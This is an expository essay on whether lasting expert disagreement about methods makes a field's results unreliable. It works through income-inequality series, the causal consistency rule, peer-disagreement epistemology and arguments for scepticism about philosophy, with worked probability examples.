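# Does expert disagreement about methods make a research field's results unreliable?

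## The question and the argument behind it

Experts in a research field can disagree about methods as well as about what is true. Disputes about method occur throughout economics, epidemiology and biology, and some have lasted for many years with able people on each side. These disputes raise the question of whether people who rely on a field without working in it should trust its results when its experts cannot agree on which procedures to use. Philosophers have written extensively about how a person should respond when an equally able person disagrees. Dellsén and Baghramian, in *Disagreement in Science*, observe that much less of this work deals with the sciences, where disagreements seldom come from a simple mistake and more often come from different methods or background assumptions.

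The measurement of income inequality in the United States is a clear case. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, found that top income shares are lower, and have grown less since 1980, than other studies of tax data had reported. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in a comment on that article also titled *Income Inequality in the United States*, defended their own series, which rises much more steeply. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, a primer on the dispute, shows the two series side by side. After taxes and government transfers, the share of national income going to the top 1% rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019 on the Piketty team's figures, and from 8% to 9% on Auten and Splinter's. Both teams start from the same tax returns and set out to measure the same thing.

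The gap exists because much national income never appears on a tax return, and each team has to decide who received it. Partnerships are the largest single item. American tax law lets them write off assets faster than the assets lose value, so a good part of their profit goes untaxed, equal to 2.2% of national income in 2019. Piketty and colleagues assign this money to people who report partnership profits or losses, which gives 65% of it to the top 1%. They calculate that Auten and Splinter spread most of it over the self-employed, so that only 11% reaches the top 1%. Multiplying 2.2% of national income by the difference of 54 percentage points gives about 1.2 points of the top 1% share before tax. Piketty and colleagues calculate that eight choices of this sort explain about three-quarters of the disagreement over how far the after-tax share has risen since 1979.

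The two sides also agree on a good deal. Piketty and colleagues describe the growing concentration of income reported on tax returns as uncontroversial. Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) reproduces a reply in which Splinter accepts that adding unreported income hardly changes the top 1% share if tax audits are the guide, but objects that the Piketty team's own method raises it. Much of the disagreement is about how to treat income that nobody can trace.

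### The argument

A reader who meets this dispute may reason as follows.

1. Qualified experts in the field persistently disagree about which methods work.
2. Persistent disagreement among qualified experts lowers the reliability of their field's results, or shows it to be low.
3. So the field's results are unreliable.

Step 2 is the bridge premise. Seipel's *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement* uses that name for a step in the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that outsiders should not expect philosophy to give them true beliefs. In Brennan's argument, the chance of reaching the truth is inversely proportional to the amount of disagreement. Step 2 is looser and does not specify a rate.

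The claim that disagreement about methods makes results unreliable can mean two things. Disagreement could lower reliability, for example by splitting a field into camps that stop checking each other's work. It could also be a symptom of a problem that already makes results unreliable, such as methods too weak to settle the field's questions. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

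Reliability here means the share of a method's or a field's answers that are true, over a stated range of questions. The range matters because two methods can agree on one question and disagree on another. Both income series show that the top 1%'s share of after-tax income rose between 1960 and 2019, but they disagree about whether it rose by more than three percentage points, so one of them must be wrong about that.

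The conclusion also needs a threshold for reliability. Brennan counts a method as reliable if it is more likely to get things right than wrong, so the threshold is 50%. A coin flip gets yes-or-no questions right 50% of the time. With ten possible answers, a random guess is right only 10% of the time, so a method that was right 45% of the time would be very informative but still unreliable by this standard. A field whose reliability fell from 95% to 90% would be less reliable than before but would still count as reliable.

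People who worry about expert disagreement often confuse two conclusions, that a field's reliability is low and that nobody knows how high it is. Suppose someone has checked 1,000 results from field A and found 600 of them true. Nobody has checked field B, and as far as anyone knows, its reliability is equally likely to be any value between 20% and 100%. The best single guess is 60% for both. If someone then checks ten more results from each field and finds them all true, the estimate for A rises to 60.4%, while the estimate for B rises to about 92%. Pittard discusses this difference in *Disagreement, reliability, and resilience*, using "resilience" to mean how confident one is in an estimate of reliability, as distinct from the estimate itself.

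The two conclusions also call for different responses. Someone who learns that a field's reliability is low should discount its results, whereas someone who learns only that it is unknown has a reason to check some of them. Arguments from disagreement do not always make clear which conclusion they support. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* describes a pessimist about philosophy who starts from the premise that we have no way to tell who is reliable and concludes that no philosophical judgment is justified. That premise makes reliability unknown, and nobody has measured it and found it to be low.

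### Answers, methods and what to work on

The income teams disagree about answers (whether the share rose by six points or by one) and about methods (who should count as the owner of the untaxed profit). Researchers can also agree on an answer while disagreeing about methods. Dellsén and Baghramian summarise a case from the philosopher Michaela Massimi in which physicists at the turn of the twentieth century, including J. J. Thomson and Max Planck, reached the same conclusion about the smallest unit of electric charge but worked in different theoretical frameworks and justified it by different principles. So a dispute about methods is best understood as disagreement over which procedures produce trustworthy answers, whether or not those answers differ, while a dispute about answers is disagreement over what is true of the thing the field studies.

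Researchers also disagree about which research is worth doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates disagreement over what to believe from disagreement over what to do. A doctor who finds the cases for surgery and medication equally strong can suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to choose what to do, because putting off the operation amounts to deciding not to operate. A laboratory deciding how to spend its budget is in the same position. Dellsén and Baghramian report Dunja Šešelja's point that a scientist can pursue a theory while disbelieving it. Two scientists could accept all the same results and trust all the same methods but still disagree about which research to fund.

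Step 1 concerns methods, so anyone who cites a dispute to support it has to establish what the dispute is about, which can be hard. Weinberger and Bradley (2020), in *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science*, point out that philosophers usually write about people who know that they disagree and which claim they disagree about. Scientists often don't know one or both of these things. Biologists who experiment on stem cells have mostly ignored a group of mathematical modellers who offer to explain how the cells behave, so the two groups disagree but hardly argue. Economists reject certain models borrowed from physics because these hold the total amount of money fixed. The objection seems factual, but the modellers defend the fixed total as a legitimate simplification.

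Disputes like these may also have no halfway point between the opposing positions. That would be a problem for conciliationism, the view that people should move towards the opinion of someone who disagrees with them but is equally well placed to judge.

### Is consistency an assumption or a theorem?

The most detailed example in Weinberger and Bradley comes from epidemiology, the study of health and disease in populations. Researchers who want to know what a treatment does often write Y(x) for the outcome a given person would have under treatment x. The consistency rule, which looks like a truism, connects this notation to the data: if the person in fact receives treatment x, the outcome that follows is Y(x).

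Cole and Frangakis argued in 2009 that the consistency statement in causal inference is an assumption, and that it can fail because treatments come in versions. For example, LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and HDL cholesterol lowers it, so the same drop in total cholesterol can help or harm a patient, depending on which type fell. "The outcome under lower cholesterol" therefore does not refer to a single outcome unless we assume that the versions do not matter.

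VanderWeele added a second worry in a comment on their article. A training course may help a woman find work if she chose to attend, but not if an official made her attend and she resented it. Because the effect differs for the same woman, this is separate from the familiar problem that volunteers are unlike other people.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl answered both in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference* by arguing that the rule is a theorem. Pearl defines Y(x) as the outcome that would occur if the treatment were x, and gives rules for working it out from a diagram of causes. Consistency follows from those rules without further assumptions. If compulsion causes resentment and resentment affects employment, then the model should include resentment as a separate cause. If the resentment would cancel the whole benefit of the course, it is false to say that the woman would have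 a job if she attended.

By this stage it is hard to say what the two sides disagree about. Neither denies that the resentful trainee may stay unemployed, and Pearl grants that such effects can be very hard to discover. Weinberger and Bradley trace the dispute to different ideas of what a model is for. Those who call consistency an assumption tie Y(x) to a particular experiment and want researchers to declare every step beyond it. Pearl wants concepts that mean the same thing in every model, as in geometry, where Pythagoras's theorem is true of ideal triangles and people with local knowledge judge whether a real one comes close enough. Each side thinks the other strikes the wrong balance between clear theory and closeness to measurement.

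On this reading, the parties are largely disputing which research strategy will be more fruitful. The question is therefore partly about what to work on, although it first looked like one of logic and then one of method. The parties might not accept this interpretation. The dispute still has practical consequences. For example, it affects whether epidemiologists may speak of the effect of obesity without specifying how a person's weight would change.

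### Persistence and qualification

The consistency dispute continues. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, treat the rule as an assumption and see good reasons to suspect that it often fails in practice, but note that some people consider it an axiom. They introduce a number, K, for the difference between the effect that appears when people come to a treatment in the ordinary way and the effect that an intervention would have. A researcher who can set limits on K can then set limits on the true effect. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, still describe it as debatable whether the rule is an assumption or a theorem, seventeen years after Cole and Frangakis raised the question.

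The length of a disagreement matters to the argument because many disagreements have ordinary causes, such as mistakes. The Piketty team, for example, at first counted too many transfers between retirement accounts as income, and later corrected the error. Researchers correct such errors over time, provided that they read each other's work. When a dispute survives years of criticism, other explanations become more likely. The evidence may be too thin to settle the matter, or each side may rely on assumptions that nobody can test. The parties may want different things from their methods, or their interests and training may keep them from changing their positions. These explanations have different implications for reliability, and the length of a dispute does not show which of them apply.

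Step 1 also requires the parties to be qualified. Philosophers usually describe a qualified party as an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as able to judge a question as oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the relevant factors, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and freedom from bias, and allows strength in one to make up for weakness in another. The clearest test is a shared track record. In the encyclopedia's example, two students know that when their answers to a mathematics problem have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong 20% of the time.

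Scientists who dispute a method rarely have such a record, so outsiders judge them by their education, experience and publications. Even these may mislead, because an expert in one method can be close to a novice in another. Weinberger and Bradley draw on studies of laboratories where molecular biologists could not assess the modellers' mathematics and the modellers underestimated how much skill experiments take.

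Still, the argument doesn't require the people on each side to be exact equals. It only requires that each side include people whom an outsider has no independent reason to discount. Holding the wrong view on the disputed question can't count as such a reason, but refusing to engage with the other side can. Dellsén and Baghramian report Jamie Shaw's argument that this refusal is the real fault of climate "sceptics", more than someone having manufactured the controversy.

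Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and to check that they do, currently disagree about two methods. The first is interpretability, which studies the internal workings of a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, to explain or predict what it does. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability tools reveal how a network arrives at its outputs or produce explanations that only look right. The second is debate, a way of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less able judge. Researchers disagree about whether the judge would find the truth or side with the more persuasive system.

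## How researchers should respond when equals disagree

Philosophers who write about disagreement usually start with two epistemic peers who learn that they have reached different answers to the same question, and ask how confident each should now be. Examples of this kind can make the bridge premise look obvious, but that premise is about a whole field rather than two people.

### The restaurant bill

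Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. One of them works out in her head that each share is $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired, drunk or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that the first diner should become much less confident in $43 and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

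In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly calls the demanding version of conciliationism the equal weight view, which holds that a peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as one's own. He names Adam Elga and Richard Feldman among its defenders. Feldman concludes that peers who disagree should suspend judgment.

The diner may object that she does have a reason to think her friend is wrong, because the sum comes to $43. Christensen replies that, before doing the sum, she would have said that she and her friend were equally likely to be wrong if they disagreed. She also knew that her own calculation would look right to her in that case, so the fact that it now does is no evidence in her favour. Similarly, if two equally good watches show 4:10 and 4:20, she has no reason to trust one more because it is on her wrist.

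Christensen therefore proposes that people judge who has probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. They can still reject some answers. If the friend had said $450, which is more than the whole bill, the diner could keep her opinion, because checking a share against the total is much less error-prone than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently didn't check. But being very sure isn't enough to justify keeping an opinion. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that a friend's lottery ticket lost should still become far less sure if the friend adds up the numbers on the ticket and finds that it won.

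Conciliationists also point out that the diner can't learn that she is better at arithmetic than her friend just by comparing their answers. Suppose, though, that she could reasonably be 70% sure of her own answer every time the two disagreed. After 100 disagreements, she could conclude that she had been right in about 70 of them and was therefore better at arithmetic, although nobody had checked any of the sums.

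### How far to move

A simple calculation shows how much confidence a researcher should lose when an equal disagrees. Suppose that A and B answer yes-or-no questions, that either answer is equally likely beforehand, and that each of them is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so B is no more likely to be wrong on a question that A gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, on average, both are right on 81, both are wrong on 1, only A is right on 9, and only B is right on 9. Each is right on half of the 18 questions where they disagree, so on learning that they disagree, each should lower their confidence in their own answer from 90% to 50%.

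If B is right only 70% of the time, A alone is right on 27 questions (0.9 × 0.3 × 100) and B alone on 7 (0.1 × 0.7 × 100). A is then right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, and should fall from 90% to about 79%. B should fall from 70% to 21%, which means switching to A's answer. In general, if A is right with probability p and B with probability q, A's confidence after a disagreement should be

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

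If A and B are right equally often, each has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree, whether or not their errors are independent. This is because there must be as many questions that only A gets right as questions that only B gets right. Independence does matter when one is right more often than the other. For example, if B made all of A's mistakes and some others, A would be right every time they disagreed.

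The 50% also depends on there being only two possible answers. In the restaurant, both diners can be wrong. If each is independently right 90% of the time and they never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 19 bills in 100, and both are wrong on one of those. When they disagree, each should therefore be about 47% confident in their own answer.

### Kelly's total evidence view

These calculations use the track records of A and B but none of the evidence on the question itself. Kelly thinks the equal weight view is wrong to leave that evidence out. In his example, two people study the same large body of evidence, and one ends up 80% confident of a claim while the other ends up 20% confident. Suppose 20% is the right reading of the evidence. Under the equal weight view, both should still move to 50% once they learn each other's opinions, whatever the evidence was.

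Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view. After they meet, the two people have both the original evidence and the fact that they read it differently. Their opinions are about equally strong and point in opposite directions, which is some reason to move towards 50%. But the original evidence still counts against the claim, so the reasonable level of confidence is between 20% and 50%.

He supports this with a case in which the peers roughly agree. The evidence justifies 30% confidence in a claim, but both misread it. One arrives at 70% and the other at 90%, and they settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable opinion, although neither of them has any good reason for it.

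Kelly thinks that even a person who has read the evidence correctly should give some weight to what others conclude. If a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and one colleague after another independently declares the proof unsound, she should become less sure of it even though it is sound, because people who reason well cannot always tell that they have done so. As more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence counts for less.

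Kelly's view is harder to apply than the equal weight view, since someone who has misread the evidence will usually believe they read it correctly. Kelly would reply that how easy a rule is to apply doesn't determine whether it is reasonable. The two views agree, however, about a person who has no access to the evidence. Kelly grants that an outsider who knows only that one well-informed person is 80% confident in a claim and another is 20% confident can do no better than 50%. Most people who rely on a research field are in roughly that position.

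### The case for standing firm

Steadfastness is the view that one may keep one's opinion when a peer disagrees. The best argument for it is that evidence sometimes permits more than one reasonable opinion. Kelly describes someone who is 70% confident of a hypothesis but recognises that a slightly lower figure would be just as reasonable. This person then meets a peer who holds the slightly lower figure and considers 70% equally reasonable. Neither has discovered a mistake, so it is hard to see why either must change their opinion. Kelly is inclined to accept this argument, although his main case against the equal weight view doesn't depend on it.

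Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who have a very sick patient and two possible diagnoses. One diagnosis is simpler and the other fits the data better. The first doctor gives more weight to simplicity and is 65% confident of the simpler diagnosis, while his colleague gives more weight to fit and is 65% confident of the other. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciatingly painful. It would be strange for the first doctor to tell his colleague that her opinion has just as much support as his and then order the painful treatment anyway. He has no reason to prefer his own way of weighing evidence unless he thinks it leads to the truth more often than hers, and in that case he doesn't regard the two as equally reasonable.

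Both examples seem right, probably because the disagreements differ in size. A gap of a few percentage points rarely changes what anyone should do, but the doctors' gap changes the treatment, so each doctor needs a reason to think their own weighting is better.

Borge and Lo Guercio (2021), in *Learning from Scientific Disagreement*, defend steadfastness on other grounds. Their example is the dispute over how much weight medicine should give to randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. They argue that when scientists differ in such a basic way about evidence, the usual reasons for conciliating are missing, and they reject Christensen's demand to set aside the disputed reasoning. Their argument has some merit. A diner who sets aside one sum can still consult her friend's record, but a medical researcher who sets aside all her views about which studies to trust will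 struggle to say which of her opponent's past conclusions were correct. Still, being unable to show that her opponent is as reliable as she is does not give her a reason to think that the opponent is less reliable.

### Do scientists have peers?

All of these arguments assume that the two people are peers, but King (2012) argues in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?* that they seldom are. In an acknowledged peer disagreement, two people hold opposite beliefs about the same claim, have the same evidence, are equally disposed to respond well to it, and have good reason to think that all of this is true. These conditions rarely all hold on complex questions. King imagines two philosophers who try to share the same evidence by reading the same books, attending the same conferences and studying for the same number of hours. Hardly anyone does that, and even these two might have different intuitions,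 which some philosophers count as evidence.

One could loosen the conditions for counting two people as equals, but King thinks their disagreement would then give them less reason to doubt their own views. Two detectives may share every piece of evidence except one, and that one may settle the case. The detective who has it can reasonably ignore the other's opinion.

Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The Puzzle of Scientific Disagreement*, reject a definition that makes peers near-clones, and instead count two people as peers if they are equally well placed to judge a question. In science, this means having similar rates of success and failure in the relevant domain. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology and at Kyoto's primate research institute set up experiments and interpret the results very differently, but could still be peers on how great apes communicate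 by gesture. Some scientific institutions also act as if peers exist. When experts assess proposals for the European Union's research programme, they often average their individual scores, which treats everyone on the panel as equally able.

Cocchiaro and Trpin add that it would not help if scientists had no peers. If two people who disagree are not peers, one of them is presumably better placed to judge, and the other should give way. But this works only if they can tell who is better placed. King himself points out that they often can't, and that this is a problem of its own. People who disagree often have different evidence or use different methods, and it is unclear whose are better. King suggests that people in this position are not rational to keep their belief if they have no reason to think they are more likely to be right.

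Suppose A and B know that one of them is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, but have no idea which. They are not peers, but by symmetry each should still drop to 50% confidence in their own answer when they disagree. So the rarity of exact peers gives scientists little reason to hold firm in a disagreement. They would need independent evidence about who is more reliable, and scientists who dispute a method usually lack a shared record that could supply it.

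### Two kinds of pressure on scientists

Cocchiaro and Trpin think scientists who disagree are under pressure both to move toward each other's views and to stand firm, and that neither pressure goes away. Their main example comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson, who led the response team at Imperial College London, and Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die and whether strict measures would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run. They had more or less the same data, at first mainly from China and Italy, and neither gave way.

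Ferguson and Giesecke may both have held reasonable opinions if the data were too thin to single out one. Cocchiaro and Trpin accept that this happens in science but argue that it does not remove the pressure to conciliate. Even if both men reasoned well, at least one of them had a less accurate opinion, and neither could assume that it was the other. Ferguson also could not treat the disagreement itself as proof that Giesecke was the weaker judge, because the same reasoning would let a student dismiss two prize-winning professors.

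Ferguson said in April 2020 that most epidemiologists agreed with him. A majority can be good evidence, but Cocchiaro and Trpin doubt that this one was. Much of the relevant work had not yet been peer reviewed, so Ferguson was probably relying on the epidemiologists he knew. They may have shared his background and so reached their opinions less independently.

The pressure to stand firm comes mostly from the needs of the scientific community, which may give up too early on a true theory if everyone moves to the middle. How strong each pressure is depends on the dispute:

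- If more evidence is on its way, researchers have more reason to stand firm, because settling early could end a line of work that would have paid off. If little new evidence is likely, they have more reason to conciliate.
- If two researchers apply the same method to the same data and get different results, as in the restaurant, they should usually conciliate. If they use different methods, moving to the middle may throw away the benefit of having both. Cocchiaro and Trpin put the dispute over how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide in this group.
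- If a decision is urgent, either response can be reasonable, depending on the evidence and on what a mistake would cost.

Values also influence what scientists do. A scientist who cares a lot about individual freedom may resist evidence for strict measures. Cocchiaro and Trpin mainly describe this behavior, and leave open whether values ever make an opinion more reasonable. They conclude that Ferguson and Giesecke may well have been rational to keep their opinions.

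Much of this puzzle goes away because a scientist can pursue a theory without believing it, and the benefits to the community come from the pursuit. Borge and Lo Guercio likewise distinguish what a scientist should believe now from what will serve inquiry in the long run. But pursuit and belief may be hard to keep separate in practice. Dellsén and Baghramian report Carlos Santana's worry that scientists will wrongly assume a colleague who supports a theory also believes it, and adjust their own beliefs accordingly. Outsiders could easily make the same mistake, since they may learn little about how confident the scientists are from a public dispute in which neither side concedes.

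### Confidence on one question and reliability across many

This advice is about how confident a person should be on a disputed question, whereas the bridge premise is about how often a field's results are true. Suppose again that A and B are each right 90% of the time. They disagree on 18 questions in 100, and on those each should be only 50% confident in their own answer. Yet each is still right on 90 of the 100, and on the 82 where they agree, their shared answer is right 81 times. Someone who judged them only by their disputes would badly underestimate how often they are right.

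The advice would also be the same if A and B were much more or much less accurate. Two people who are each right 99% of the time should become 50% confident when they disagree, and so should two people who are each right 60% of the time, though the first pair would disagree on about 2 questions in 100 and the second on about 48. How often experts disagree limits how accurate they can be on average, but the advice to conciliate after a particular disagreement doesn't depend on that rate.

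A reader who knows only that two equally good experts disagree on a yes-or-no question has no reason to side with either. The arguments for standing firm don't help this reader, because they depend on the expert's own reading of the evidence. If the two teams measuring American income inequality are equally good, the reader should be unsure which is right about how far the top 1%'s share has risen. Their disagreement is no reason to doubt that the share rose at all. Both teams find that it did, although their agreement is weaker evidence than it could be because both start from the same tax returns.

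### Disputes with no midpoint

Conciliating also requires a position to move towards. In the restaurant case, diners who conciliate divide their confidence between $43 and $45 rather than concluding that each share is $44, which neither diner's arithmetic supports. A reader can divide their confidence between the two income series in the same way. An average of the two series might be a sensible guess, since some of the untraced income could belong to each group, but neither team defends a method that would produce it.

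Some disputes about methods have a midpoint. Christensen's doctors weigh evidence differently, but both weightings give probabilities for the same two diagnoses, so the doctors can compromise on 50% for each. The epidemiologists who dispute whether consistency is an assumption or a theorem have no such midpoint. Weinberger and Bradley point out that when scientists disagree about which framework suits a phenomenon, there may be no neutral framework for comparing the two and no principled way to compromise.

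A conciliationist could answer that researchers can always divide their confidence over some further claim, such as whether one framework will produce more true results than the other over the next ten years. This answer is fair when both sides agree on what counts as a true result, but it is less helpful in the consistency dispute, where the two sides seem to disagree about what a causal model is for.

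Conciliationism faces a version of this problem, because it is itself a rule for forming opinions that able philosophers reject. A conciliationist who meets an equally able defender of steadfastness should, by her own rule, become less confident in the rule. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that conciliatory rules can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself. His solution is to be conciliatory on many subjects but not on that one. A medical researcher might claim the same exemption for her basic rules about evidence, and would then reach much the same verdict on randomised trials as Borge and Lo Guercio.

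## The case that disagreement shows unreliability, and the replies

Knowing how to respond to one peer who disagrees does not show how often a whole field is right. Some philosophers have argued more directly from disagreement to unreliability, mostly about philosophy itself, where able people have disagreed over the main questions for centuries. They have made two arguments, one based on the number of competing camps and the other on what would best explain such wide and long-standing disagreement.

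### Counting camps

Brennan (2010), in *Scepticism about Philosophy*, imagines a woman who has no philosophical opinions and is deciding whether to study philosophy. She wants true beliefs about matters such as what justice is, and wants equally to avoid false ones. If she cared only about having true beliefs, she could adopt a doctrine at random, since it might be right. But suppose she counts a true belief as +1, a false belief as −1 and no belief as 0. If philosophy gives her a true belief with probability p and a false one otherwise, her expected score is p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 50%. Brennan argues that she should stay agnostic unless philosophy meets that standard.

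He compares her to an air traveller. Thousands of people who want to go to São Paulo board flights from Dallas-Fort Worth at random, without knowing where the planes are going. Only a few hundred land in São Paulo. Philosophers may be worse off, because the travellers at least find out where they have landed.

Brennan imagines that ten theories of consciousness each have the support of 10% of the members of the American Philosophical Association, and that one of the ten is true. In this example, the members are epistemic peers, and everyone who studies the subject ends up accepting one of the theories. A newcomer then has about a 10% chance of accepting the true one. Brennan calls the assumption that one of them is true optimistic. If all ten are false, the newcomer has no chance of accepting a true theory.

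He concludes that the more peers disagree, the less likely a newcomer is to reach the truth. Seipel calls this step the bridge premise and restates it as an inverse proportion. The proportion is exact if the camps are equal in size, one of them is right, and disagreement is measured by the number of camps. A newcomer then has a 20% chance of reaching the truth with five camps and a 5% chance with twenty. The proportion is a special case of a more general limit on accuracy, and it needs correcting when the camps differ in size.

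Real camps differ in size. Seipel quotes results, which he consulted in 2013, from a survey of philosophy faculty, PhDs and graduate students by the online database PhilPapers. The last column of the table applies Brennan's reasoning to three of the survey questions, on the assumption that a newcomer's chance of joining each listed camp is proportional to its size. It excludes respondents who chose none of those camps.

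| Question | Respondents accepting or leaning towards each view | Newcomer's chance of a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Does God exist? | No 69.7%, yes 16.4% | 81% if the answer is no, 19% if it is yes |
| Do abstract objects, such as numbers, exist? | No 40.8%, yes 36.3% | 53% if the answer is no, 47% if it is yes |
| What is the basis of morality? | Duties 25.9%, consequences 23.6%, virtues 18.2% | 38%, 35% or 27%, depending on which theory is true |

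The question about morality is the only one on which the newcomer's chance of being right is below 50% whichever view is true. On the existence of God, her chance depends heavily on whether the majority is right, which a survey can't establish. Dustin Olson points out in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* that agreement among scientists under Stalin's influence should not have made anyone more confident in what they agreed on.

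The result also depends on which questions one counts. In the ten-camp case, only 10% of philosophers give the right answer to "Which theory is true?" But suppose someone asks them, for each of the ten theories, whether it is true. A philosopher who holds a false theory is wrong about that theory and the true one, but right to reject the other eight. On average, the philosophers get 82% of these answers right. That isn't impressive, since a person who rejected all ten theories would get 90%, but the difference between 10% and 82% shows that a figure for reliability means little unless it comes with the range of questions it covers.

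For Brennan's argument to work, his newcomer must also end up in a camp more or less by chance. Brennan admits that real people don't. A Christian who takes up philosophy is more likely than an atheist to become a moral realist, and a graduate student at Harvard is more likely to become a Kantian than one at the Australian National University. He uses randomness as a substitute for whatever process really forms philosophical beliefs, and concedes in a note that a person with no prior commitments might reach the truth more often than everyone else. If philosophers' errors come mainly from opinions they held when they started, the size of the camps would be weak evidence of how such a person would do. But she would need some evidence that the errors do come from there before relying on that reply.

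The arguments for steadfastness do not much help a newcomer who wants true beliefs. Brennan is willing to grant that philosophers who disagree may all be justified in keeping their opinions. He defends only outsider scepticism, the view that people without philosophical opinions should not acquire any, and not insider scepticism, the view that philosophers who disagree should give theirs up. Even a guarantee of justified beliefs would not satisfy the newcomer, because a justified belief can be false.

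The number of camps is therefore a good reason to doubt their answers to a question only if those answers are incompatible. People who rely on a science also don't have to choose a camp, because they can limit themselves to results that every camp accepts.

### What would explain the disagreement?

Goldberg (2009), in *Reliabilism in Philosophy*, presents three claims that each seem defensible but can't all be true: a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it, a philosopher's beliefs on contested questions do not come from a reliable process, and some of those beliefs are justified.

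Lo Guercio, in *A puzzle for philosophers*, sets out several of Goldberg's arguments for the second claim. One is that people who share a method keep reaching incompatible conclusions, so the method can't be producing mostly true beliefs. Another is that philosophers use the same methods as everyone else, but these methods work poorly on contested questions, as eyesight does in poor light.

Goldberg's later work concerns what he calls systematic disagreement. As Olson reports, this is disagreement that covers a range of connected issues, has supporters on each side in the wider community, and is unlikely to end soon. Goldberg infers that there is a serious chance that at least one side is unreliable, and that no philosopher can be sure it isn't their own. In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, he holds that it is unreasonable to think anyone has even a justified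 belief on such questions, though he acknowledges that this view is very controversial.

Hilary Kornblith reaches a similar conclusion by comparing philosophy with other subjects. He argues that logic, mathematics and science have made cumulative progress but philosophy has made none that anyone can demonstrate, so philosophers lack the credentials to be authorities on their own questions (summarised in Ables 2015, *Disagreement and Philosophical Progress*).

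Unreliability by itself doesn't explain why a disagreement lasts, though these arguments treat it as the best explanation. In the earlier example, two people each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, and disagree on 18. They would settle those 18 within a day if they could look up the answers, but without a check that both accept, they might disagree indefinitely while being just as accurate. Two people who guess at random would also stop disagreeing if they could look up the answers. The length of a dispute is therefore better evidence that a field lacks an agreed check than that its members are usually wrong.

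Being unable to check answers does lower reliability. If the two people can look up the 18 disputed answers, each ends up with 99 correct answers out of 100, because the only remaining error is the one they share. If they can't, each stays at 90. So a lasting dispute is some evidence that a field is less reliable than it could be, though 90% is not low. The lack of a check also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how reliable the field is. In many cases, then, the best explanation of a long dispute is stronger evidence that a field's reliability is unknown than that it is low.

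Grundmann, in *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism Cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat*, offers a different explanation. He imagines two young philosophers, Yoko and Zoe, who disagree about whether other possible worlds exist in the same way as the actual one. They are equally intelligent and well trained, publish in equally good journals, know the same arguments, and have debated the question for years, so they would have found any simple mistake by now. Grundmann thinks they probably weigh the merits of theories differently: Yoko cares most about how much a theory explains, and Zoe about how few kinds of thing it requires. In effect they use different methods, and two methods that often conflict are unlikely to be equally reliable. On this explanation, one may be much more reliable than the other, although an observer can't tell which.

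### Olson's reply

Olson objects both to the comparison with science and to the conclusion about individual beliefs. Scientists haven't agreed on some of their biggest questions either. Biologists don't know how life on Earth began, and physicists haven't reconciled their best theory of gravity with quantum mechanics, but nobody concludes that either field has made no progress. Philosophers' disputes also often rest on a good deal of agreement. Followers of John Rawls and Robert Nozick have argued about distributive justice for about fifty years, but both groups accept liberal democracy and regard individuals as free and equal.

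Olson's example of an individual belief concerns the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Bert imagines someone who reads the time from a clock she has trusted for years, but which stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but she does not seem to know what time it is. Suppose Bert is the first person to notice this problem, and nobody has yet replied. On the sceptical view, his conclusion is unreasonable simply because his field is full of disagreement. Yet most specialists now accept that such cases are a serious problem for the theory. Olson concludes that disagreement in a field is only part of a person's evidence. It gives Bert a reason to be humble, but does not force him to give up a conclusion he has a good argument for.

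This is a good reply to the claim that nobody in philosophy can have a justified belief. It is less reassuring to an outsider, because the example relies on hindsight. Many philosophers have had new arguments that nobody had yet answered, and plenty of those arguments later failed. When an outsider first hears Bert's argument, she doesn't know whether it will fail too. But Olson is right that a field's average can be a poor guide to a particular result, especially when there is good independent evidence for it.

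### The whole field may be the wrong thing to assess

Another objection is that "philosophy" is too broad a category. Philosophers use many methods, and some could be reliable even if the field as a whole is not. Grundmann's *Doubts about philosophy?* illustrates this with a basketball team that scores on half its shots. We can't infer from this alone that each player does the same, because a few excellent players may be making up for some terrible ones.

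Goldberg's argument could avoid this problem if philosophers were all equally reliable. Grundmann replies that even equal reliability isn't enough, because one person can use several methods. He describes a world with two philosophers, two methods and six yes-or-no questions. One method always gives the true answer and the other always gives the false one. The first philosopher uses the good method on the first three questions and the bad one on the rest, while the second does the reverse. They disagree on every question and each is right half the time, so only half of the field's answers are true, even though one of its methods is always right.

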